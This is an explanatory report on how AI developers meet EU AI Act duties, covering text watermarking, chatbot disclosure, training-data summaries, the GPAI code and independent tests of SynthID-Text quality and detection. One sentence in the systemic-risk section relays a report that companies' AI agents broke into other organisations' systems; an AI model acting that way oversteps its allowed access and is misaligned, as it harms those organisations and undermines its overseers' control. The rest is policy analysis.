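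DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run, so its own chatbot produces only some of the text its models generate. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that each run the same DeepSeek model and watermark its text with their own key. A reader checking a post for a watermark would have to try a hundred detectors.

False alarms would also add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and the errors are independent, at least one of the hundred would flag a purely human text about 63% of the time. At 0.1% per detector, the figure would still be about 10%. A shared checking service would make the search easier, but it would not remove this problem unless it also used stricter thresholds or a signpost to the right detector.

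A company that hosts the model and offers its own chatbot must mark the answers. If it only sells access to the model, the duty falls on its customers, which is also why OpenAI can leave its API text unmarked. Hof's assumption that every host has the duty to mark is therefore not quite right. Those customers may again have no control over how the model selects words, but a firm that runs the model on its own computers can add a watermark itself, for instance with Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text.

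### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The developers have written much less about Article 50(1), which requires that users be told when they are talking to an AI chatbot. This duty had no grace period. OpenAI's help page on the Act covers banned uses, training data and the marking of content, but not this notice. Anthropic's support page covers marking and leaves customers to assess the rest of Article 50 themselves. Neither omission suggests that ChatGPT or Claude lacks the notice, since the law requires it in the product, not on a help page. If another firm builds a chatbot on these developers' models and sells it under its own brand, that firm must provide the notice.

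### What was in place on 2 December

Anthropic had the most complete public record when the grace period ended. The following day's version of its support page listed watermarks and credentials for all 19 models, though the table appears to limit marking for the oldest, Opus 3, to Anthropic's own products.

OpenAI's position is less certain. In October it expected to introduce the watermark in ChatGPT and Codex "over the coming weeks", which would have met the deadline. A month later TIMEWELL could not confirm that the watermark had reached users, and OpenAI's restrictions on the detector make this hard for outsiders to test. The API offered marking from 5 October, but each customer with an older chatbot had to switch it on by 2 December or find another solution.

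EU-wide technical standards for marking, and detailed rules for making detectors work together, were also still in preparation on the day the marking duty took effect, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The public had no effective way to check text. Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to several of today's watermarks, told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors.

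## Model documentation and training-data summaries

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they built them. A developer has to meet the Article 53 duties itself, whereas under Article 50, which regulates what AI systems produce, it can leave the marking of API text to its customers.

Only one of the four documents that the article requires is public:

| What the provider must prepare | Who gets to see it |
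|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model's design, size, training, data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on what the model can and can't do, and how to integrate it | Firms that build systems on the model |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | No duty to publish it |
| A summary of the content used for training | Everyone |

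A software firm that builds a travel chatbot on OpenAI's API is entitled to the integration information but not to the full technical documentation. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The copyright policy matters because EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Websites often do this in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may copy. In a July reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) explained that the policy must provide for identifying and respecting these reservations. It noted that Case C-250/25, on how to interpret the text and data mining exception, was still pending before the Court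 of Justice.

Developers publish some documents that Article 53 does not require. OpenAI, for example, refers customers to its system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, and to a framework that explains how its practices fit the GPAI code. OpenAI decides what these documents cover, but its training-data summary has to answer the Commission's questions.

### Reporting on models with systemic risk

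The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers that follow the GPAI code also give the AI Office a report on each model and a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage risk in general. The framework must state who in the company is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after their AI agents broke into other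 organisations' systems. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents.

### Who signed the GPAI code

The GPAI code is the transparency code's voluntary counterpart for Articles 53 and 55. Its transparency chapter contains a form for the confidential documentation, its copyright chapter covers the copyright policy, and its safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. When the Commission confirmed the code in August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

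Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, plus xAI for one chapter, and gives no reason for the difference. The companies' positions on the two codes don't always match:

| Company | GPAI code | Transparency code, provider section |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
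| Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not on the November list |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not on the November list |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Apple, DeepSeek, Midjourney | Not on the list | Not on the November list |

Meta argued in 2025 that the GPAI code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Perhaps it signed the transparency code a year later because it already marked images, while the GPAI code deals with training data and copyright, where commitments could be more burdensome. xAI signed only the GPAI code's safety and security chapter, saying that it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta has to do so for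 all the duties the GPAI code covers.

Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. According to Uuk, its meeting on 17 July 2026 covered "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a developer reserves the right to consider releasing a less safe model if competitors have already done so. The AI Office told the companies that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence and safeguards. The meeting also covered the commitment to publish which crawlers a company uses and how they respond to robots.txt, and to notify rightsholders automatically of changes.

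None of this covers the public summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template is mandatory and the only guidance for the summary, so Meta and xAI must use the same template as every other provider.

### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. For each type of content, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

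The required detail depends on where the data came from:

- Public datasets: the provider names every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used for that type of content.
- Licensed data: the provider only discloses whether it has commercial licences and for what types of content, since the rightsholders already know about their own contracts.
- Other private datasets: the provider names those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
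- Crawled websites: the provider names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- User data and AI-generated data: the provider describes the services the user data came from and names the models that generated the synthetic data, if they are on the market.

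The provider also describes how it respects copyright reservations and removes illegal content. It does not have to list individual works, because the Commission considers that this would go beyond a "summary".

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for using broad ranges instead of the exact figures the organisation had proposed for the size and composition of datasets. Readers can learn very little from these ranges. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same top range for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

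### A year of duties without enforcement

Article 53 became applicable on 2 August 2025. Models on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A newer model needs its training-data summary by the day it goes on the market. The Commission could not enforce this until 2 August 2026, so for a year a developer could release a new model without a summary and face no penalty. Since that date, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

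OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both companies put a very brief description of the training data in the model card, and Mistral did something similar in its technical documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that none of these descriptions came close to the detail the EU template requires.

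*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, although the template for the summaries had been available since July 2025.

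The summaries started to appear as the enforcement date approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission's powers began. GPT-5.5 had been available to customers since April. The summary for the older GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 summaries. The count on the lab's running scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. The lab is at Trinity College Dublin, and two of the January study's three authors work there.

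Part of this increase comes from new models and a longer search. Another explanation for the gaps, from Maynard, is that most of the missing developers were using the 2027 deadline. That works for older models but not for GPT-5.5 or any other model released after August 2025. The dates on OpenAI's summaries suggest that the prospect of enforcement had more effect than the duty alone. OpenAI's more recent summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated the day before the model went on the market, also fits this. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 was ready on launch day, 23 July, shortly before the enforcement powers began.

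Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the GPAI code, but signing evidently did not make them publish their training-data summaries on time. This is weak evidence against the code, which does not cover the summaries. But it shows that a company's signature on a voluntary code is a poor guide to whether it meets its other duties under the same law.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests went to developers that had published no training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

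### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 separate checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. Each check scores 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and important checks count for more. The researchers combine the scores into two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness, and convert each into a grade. Transparency means how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness means how easily people can find, understand and use it.

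In the January study, the summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

The scoreboard now includes the large developers:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
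|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Meta, which refused the GPAI code, has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed it.

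A grade of C does not prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers count optional fields as mandatory and a summary that satisfies the template could still lose points. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. In the January study, one researcher scored each summary and a second reviewed the score with the first, which is less reliable than two independent scores. Companies with simple data sources also have an easier task. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed images, so most of the difficult questions don't apply to it. The grades can't show whether the answers are true, because nobody outside the companies has audited the data.

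Some of the lab's findings don't depend on the scoring. In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which dated version they used. Mistral did not identify its crawler in the summary, so site owners who want to block it would have to find its name elsewhere.

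The lab also had trouble finding the summaries, which are not listed in any central register. The Commission wants them clearly visible on the company's website and wherever the model is available, but OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. By the lab's preliminary count, 46 models that need a summary still don't have one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these may not need their own, because one summary can cover several versions of a model if the content is identical.

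### What a newspaper could learn about GPT-6 Astra

Suppose a regional Spanish newspaper with a free website and a paid archive wants to know whether OpenAI used its articles to train GPT-6 Astra, when OpenAI copied them, and how to prevent this in future. The newspaper's main source is OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Of the newspaper's questions, OpenAI most clearly answers the one about preventing use of its content. OpenAI states that its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt and not to get around paywalls. If the newspaper blocks GPTBot, OpenAI also takes steps to apply that choice to public web datasets, where the signal is available.

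The newspaper learns much less about whether OpenAI used the articles. OpenAI names Common Crawl, which has a public index, so the newspaper can check whether the archive contains its pages. But it can't tell which version of the archive OpenAI used or whether its pages remained after filtering.

The template asks for a list of the top 10% of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file. In its FAQ, the Commission also tells rightsholders to expect a list. OpenAI instead gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". If it crawled a million sites, a proper list would contain 100,000 names, and the newspaper might well be among them. OpenAI could point out that the Commission's explanatory notice describes this item as a summary in "narrative form", but a few categories would not need a downloadable file.

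Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is no better on this point. Besides a few categories, it mentions "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", a description that excludes almost no website owners. It discloses that some training data came from "acquired physical texts", which a book publisher would want to know, but it gives no titles.

OpenAI's list of large public datasets is also surprisingly short. OpenAI ticks text, images, audio and video but names only Common Crawl, and only for text. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of at most 3% each total at most 99%. The same applies to audio and video. Such a remarkably even mix is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to confirm it.

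The newspaper can't find out when OpenAI copied its articles either. OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so either some of the material comes from someone else's earlier crawl or the dates refer to the age of the pages. Site owners couldn't have blocked GPTBot by name before OpenAI announced it in 2023. The copying date matters because a reservation of rights may not help the newspaper with copies OpenAI made before the reservation.

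The articles could also have reached OpenAI in ways the newspaper can't trace. OpenAI obtained private datasets from third parties but describes them only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template offers yes or no as answers to whether OpenAI has commercial licences, but OpenAI adds a box marked "Other" and explains that its partnerships may include access to archives. A subscriber might have pasted an article from the paid archive into ChatGPT, and OpenAI may train on such conversations, depending on the user's settings.

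Even in a perfect summary, a list of domains could show a newspaper that OpenAI had used its website, but not which articles. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular site, but this is voluntary. The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the template correctly but doesn't investigate individual works, so the newspaper would have to turn to mediation or a national court to find out more.

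In May 2026 the Commission began a consultation on whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

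## What a public statement of compliance establishes

A developer has to answer the Commission's questions in its training-data summary, but it can word its public account of how it marks AI-generated content as it likes. These accounts mix four kinds of statement that are easy to confuse but prove very different things: signatures, promises about future products, descriptions of what is already in use, and measured results.

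### Signatures, promises, descriptions and measurements

| Statement | What it proves | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The company has told the AI Office that it intends to follow the code | Whether any product carries a mark yet | The company's compliance document and tests of its products |
| Promise | What the company said it would do | Whether it did so, and when | A check of the product after the promised date |
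| Description | What the company says it runs | Whether that is accurate, and how well the mark works | Samples from the product and a detector that outsiders can use |
| Measured result | How the mark performed in one test, if the company reports it honestly | Whether it performs as well on other text and in the actual product | A repeat of the test by outsiders on the product |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the transparency code by 2 August 2026. Ten days later, Axios still described OpenAI as watermarking mainly images and audio. OpenAI had not broken any commitment, because the grace period for ChatGPT had months left. But anyone who took its signature as evidence that ChatGPT's text was watermarked would have been wrong.

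Promises are easier to check if they come with a date. Anthropic has kept its August promise to mark older models, if its December support page is accurate. Its promise of a detector is harder to judge. Anthropic mentioned the detector in answer to the question "How do I check if a piece of text was written by Claude?", but an ordinary user still can't check this. The commitment to mark new models from launch is more useful because outsiders can test it at each launch.

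A description is more useful when it is specific enough for someone to contradict. Anthropic's warning that six models may lose the watermark at non-default settings is a good example, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Other parts of its account are less clear. Anthropic says on its support page that the watermark applies to "all generated text" from supported models, but says in the August article that it "isn't applied" where only one word would be right. Perhaps both describe the same software, which runs at every word but has no effect when only one word fits. Or Anthropic may switch the watermark off below some level of entropy. A customer who wants to know whether a table of figures is watermarked can't tell which is true.

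OpenAI reports measured detection rates of 80% and 95%, along with the length of the text, the subject and the false-positive rate. Although OpenAI chose the test, those details show which conditions the results apply to. Anthropic gives no figures or method for its internal tests of quality. Since nobody can repeat those tests or find a flaw in them, they deserve about as much weight as a description.

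### Which claims outsiders can check

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) sort twelve contested claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle them. They collected the claims after Anthropic's announcement in August. The claims come from users who objected, from Anthropic and Google, and from OpenAI, which explained in 2024 why it had built a text watermark but not released it.

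They use three categories:

- Anyone can test the claim with public tools and models.
- The test needs the developer's cooperation, for example pairs of answers from the same model with and without the watermark, or a detector that returns a score instead of a yes or no.
- No outside experiment can settle the claim, and checking it requires institutions that do not exist yet, such as an accredited auditor with access to the secret keys.

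Many of the claims fall into two categories at once, because evidence about a watermarking method is not evidence about a company's deployment of it:

| Claim | For the published method | For a company's product |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark does, or doesn't, reduce quality | Anyone can test | Needs the developer |
| Readers can't perceive it | Anyone can test | Needs the developer |
| It adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens | Not in dispute | Anyone can test |
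| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite, or is useless, or inescapable | Anyone can test | Needs the developer |
| It also flags human writing that the model only edited | Not classified | Needs the developer |
| Even a low false-positive rate wrongly flags many people | Not classified | Needs the developer and new institutions |
| It burdens some groups more, such as non-native speakers | Anyone can test | Needs the developer |
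| It does, or doesn't, identify the user | Not in dispute | Needs new institutions |

The public can test only one of these claims on the product itself. Anyone can inspect Claude's text character by character and read the token count on the bill. People have looked for hidden characters, and their findings so far are consistent with Anthropic's account.

For most of the rest, the public can test only the method. Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, so a researcher can run it on any model with downloadable parameters. To apply the result to Claude, the researcher has to assume that Anthropic runs the same configuration at the same strength and made no mistakes in adapting it, which only Anthropic knows. The configuration affects detection. In Meta's tests, faster text generation cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 89% to 50%.

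Press coverage often doesn't check whether the evidence for a company's claim comes from that company's own system. The Next Web (2026) supported Anthropic's assurance about quality with Google's result from Gemini. United Nations University was more careful. Before Anthropic had explained its watermarking method, the university suggested that Claude probably favoured a "green list" of words, and labelled this as informed speculation. The guess turned out to be wrong, and a green-list watermark affects quality differently from the one Anthropic says it uses.

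### Does a watermark make the text worse?

The technology writer John Gruber makes the best-known objection in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so software that picks words to create a hidden pattern must sometimes pass over the better word. He concludes that the watermark makes text worse "by definition" and that only the degree is open to question.

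The trouble with this argument is that an unmarked model doesn't always write its best word either, because it draws words at random. If "overcast" has a probability of 55%, the model writes something else 45% of the time. Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) accepts that models work this way. The relevant comparison is therefore between random draws with and without the watermark, and the watermark does harm only if it changes the odds.

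*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SynthID-Text, describes two configurations. In the non-distortionary configuration, candidates for the next word compete in pairs. In the distortionary one, three or more compete in each match, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 72% and another 28%. After one round of matches between two candidates, the more likely word still wins 72% of the time, averaged over all keys. With three candidates in each match, it wins just under 70% of the time, and more rounds shift the odds further towards the less likely word. Gruber's "by definition" would be correct for the three-candidate configuration and for the green and red lists that the article describes, but not for the non-distortionary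 two-candidate configuration.

The dispute therefore depends on which configuration Claude uses. Anthropic writes that the watermark only changes the source of the randomness, which fits the non-distortionary version. If that is accurate, Gruber's argument fails as a claim about average quality. He also objects that only the user's needs should influence the words. That is a value judgment, which no test of quality could refute.

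### Google's comparison on Gemini

Anthropic's main public evidence comes from a Google study, in which Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for watermarked text and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

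The experiment is impressively large but less informative than its size suggests. Google calculated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as shares of all thumbs, so they add up to 100% and amount to one measurement. They also cover only the responses that users chose to rate. Gruber calls the data worthless because nobody clicks thumbs-down over a slightly worse synonym. He is right that thumbs can't detect a subtle loss of style, but "worthless" goes too far, since a watermark that made answers confusing or wrong would presumably have affected the ratings.

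Google's smaller experiment provides better evidence on this question. Human raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google published these ratings, so others can reanalyse them. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a small model that Google lets anyone download, so the result is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues add that the Gemini test used only the non-distortionary configuration, where the mathematics already guarantees equal quality for a single response. The test did confirm that Google had implemented the method properly in Gemini.

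The transparency code's drafters defended watermarking on different grounds. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, one of the chairs, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that this was why the code exempts text below 200 tokens. Another chair, Dino Pedreschi, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make text worse. This defence is odd because the code justifies the threshold by how reliably a detector can find the mark, not by quality, and a non-distortionary watermark should not harm short texts any more than long ones. The exemption may not help Claude's users, because an answer's length is not yet determined when the first word is generated. The software would have to mark every answer from the start or leave the beginning of long ones unmarked.

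### An independent test on prose and code

Nemecek and colleagues could not switch off Claude's watermark to compare results with and without it, so they tested the method on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used Google's open-source SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary configuration.

They generated three answers to each of 500 open-ended prompts: one with the watermark, one without it but with the same seed (the number that starts the random draws), and one without it and with a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much answers differ by chance. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and ran the programs against reference tests.

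Marked and unmarked text would count as equivalent if the differences stayed within limits set in advance. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, could change by at most 5% in either direction. A language model acting as judge had to choose the marked answers between 45% and 55% of the time. The share of programs that passed their tests could change by at most five percentage points.

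| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's preference for marked text | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

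For prose, the watermark changed the text no more than a new random seed did on both models, and every measure stayed within its limits. A language model judged the text and might miss differences that a careful human reader would notice, but Google's human raters reached the same result.

The result for code is less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that scepticism about quality is "largely disproportionate". On Llama, the watermark reduced the share of working programs by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of about one working program in twenty. The confidence interval excludes zero and extends slightly beyond the five-point limit, so the experiment established equivalence on only one of the two models. The theory predicts no loss on average over all keys, so the key used may have been unlucky for these problems. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether it was.

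Detection hardly worked on code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the detector scored the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short. This matters little for compliance, because the Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking. But programmers who use Claude still get a watermark that may have a small drawback and that a detector can rarely find.

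A watermark may do less damage to Claude's text and also leave a weaker signal in it. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves a watermark less room to influence the choice of words.

### When the user asks again

All these tests, like the mathematical guarantee, concern single answers, but people often ask for several, as Keyvan (2026) points out in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*. Google's own supplement to the SynthID-Text paper reports that repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other more when they are watermarked.

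This happens because the key stays the same. Suppose two words each have a probability of 50% and compete in a single round. In half of all contexts their scores differ, and the word with the higher score wins 75% of the time. If the user clicks "retry" and the model reaches the same context, the same word has the advantage again. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments, which skews the odds further. Averaged over all contexts, neither word gains, so no single answer is worse, but the second answer is more likely to repeat word choices from the first.

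Keyvan describes a small experiment in which the consultant Natzir Turrado asked a marked open model five times about a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened in almost the same way, while three unmarked answers opened differently. Eight answers are very little evidence, but the mechanism should produce similar openings because every retry starts from the same prompt. This could also mislead someone who asks a model the same question ten times to gauge its confidence, since the ten answers are no longer independent.

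SynthID-Text can reduce the problem by keeping a record of the contexts it has marked in earlier answers and leaving them unmarked when they recur. This makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect and uses more computing power. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether Claude does this. Its statement that watermarking "does not impact the quality of Claude's output" is therefore well supported for a single piece of prose generated with this method, but much weaker for a writer who wants five different openings to choose from.

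The missing evidence for Claude is a large set of matched answers with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues argue that producing this set takes little more than changing a setting, so it is missing by choice and not because of a technical limit. Attackers can already collect as much marked text as they like, which weakens the objection a developer could raise that matched answers might help attackers learn to forge the mark.

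Since October, OpenAI's API customers have been able to turn the watermark on for some models, so they may be able to run the experiment without OpenAI publishing anything. A customer could generate output with and without the watermark and compare the two. Anyone could then test the watermark's effect on quality in those models without the developer's cooperation. The test would not show that ChatGPT uses the same settings.

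### The claim that marks identify no user

Anthropic also states that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Some users suspect that it can be. Nemecek and colleagues class both claims as needing new institutions to verify them, because critics can't demonstrate tracing from outside the company and Anthropic can't prove that there is none.

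A company can choose whether its watermark identifies users. The published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about the user, but a company could give each customer a different key. It could then test a leaked document against every key, and the matching key would identify the customer. Other watermarks can encode a short message, such as an account number, in the choice of which words to favour.

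Tracing a text to a customer by its watermark key would require a fairly long text. With a million customers, a detector that wrongly matched 1% of keys would point to 10,000 people. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the false-positive rate for each key would have to be one in 100 million. The simplified detector from the section on text watermarks would then catch half of marked texts that were about 790 tokens long, or roughly 600 words, which a press release or memo could reach.

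Nemecek and colleagues write that no external test can distinguish one shared key from many. That may be slightly too strong, because someone with two accounts could check whether both favour the same words in the same contexts, which would suggest a shared key. But this check would cover only those two accounts at that time, and Anthropic could still use separate keys for others. An auditor would have to see how many keys exist, who holds them and how the company assigns them.

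Even a proven assurance would cover only the watermark. A company that stores its users' chats can search them for a passage without using a watermark.

There is no evidence that Anthropic traces anyone this way, and its statement may well be true. But outsiders have only the company's word for the identity claim, whereas they can find good evidence for the quality claim, which the same article makes just as confidently.

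### Whether "marked" means that the law's standard is met

Even if a company truthfully states that all its text carries a watermark, the statement doesn't show that the watermark meets the four requirements of Article 50(2).

The word "watermark" can refer to several kinds of mark. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), which compares the available techniques with the Act's criteria, distinguishes marks that software adds to text outside the model's computations from marks made inside the model or during generation. Hidden characters added to finished text could count as a watermark, even though a simple clean-up program could remove them all.

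A company could publish the same statement of compliance whether its detector missed most marked passages or only a few. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector missed 61% of marked 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. Meta's researchers, using the same method on another model with a stricter false-positive rate, missed 11%. The difference may come from the models, the questions or the detector, since Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of the scores instead of the trained detector that Google also offers.

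The weaker result would not automatically break the law, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate. But Meta's result suggests that better detection is feasible, and a regulator could ask why the company had not achieved it. To answer, the company would need figures from its own product, on the kinds of text its users generate, not just a higher figure from someone else's laboratory.

A watermark could also be inactive without anyone noticing. Nemecek and colleagues point out that developers have good reason to switch it off in low-entropy text, where detection barely works, and that no developer discloses whether it does so or for how much of its output. They assume that code falls under the same duty as other text, but the Commission's guidelines contradict this. The concern still applies to mathematics and to factual answers long enough to need a mark.

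A company may also mark text that the law does not require it to mark. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers it reasonable at Claude's scale not to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it only contributed to. But marking more text than the law requires does not show that the mark is reliable enough where it is required.

Statements about images are much easier to check than statements about text. The transparency code makes public detectors the default for photos, video and audio. Determined bad actors are likely to gain the most in these media, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Rijsbosch and colleagues have also published their tools for finding watermarks in images. Public access allowed Indicator and WITNESS to find in August that most of the detectors missed some of their own company's images, even though the companies could truthfully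 say they offered a detector. No outsider has published a comparable test of the text detectors.

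## Testing a deployed model without the developer's key

Someone without access to a company's text detector can still prompt the company's model and study the answers. A presence test uses those answers to find out whether the model watermarks its text. It can't show whether the model wrote a particular essay, because that requires the developer's key.

### Looking for preferences that follow the context

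According to Anthropic's August article, Claude's watermark depends on the key and "a few words that come before", so with a fixed key it favours the same next words whenever those preceding words recur.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. They asked a model to complete a phrase such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. They used ten opening phrases and nine digits, which make 90 combinations, and collected 100 answers for each.

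Suppose an unmarked model outputs "peaches" and "plums" equally often. If the key favours "peaches" after "3333", one tournament round raises its share to 75%, whichever phrase came before the digits. After "7777", the key may favour "plums", which lowers the share of "peaches" to 25%. An unmarked model may well output "peaches" more often after "I picked", but there is no obvious reason for it to do so after a particular digit.

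The test looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. For each combination, take the share *p* of answers that name the most popular fruit and convert it into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
2. Compare each value with the typical value for its opening phrase, and flag those that are unusually high or low.
3. For each digit, count how many of the ten phrases have a flag in the same direction. The score *S* is the largest count minus the smallest, so it can't exceed 10.
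4. Shuffle the 90 values thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high, and a low one counts as a detection.

To evaluate their test, Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked seven open models themselves. The test found most of the watermarks, rarely flagged an unmarked model, and cost less than $3 per run at GPT-4o prices. It was designed for green-list watermarks, but it also detected SynthID-Text on Google's Gemma 7B. Two companion tests cover other types of watermark.

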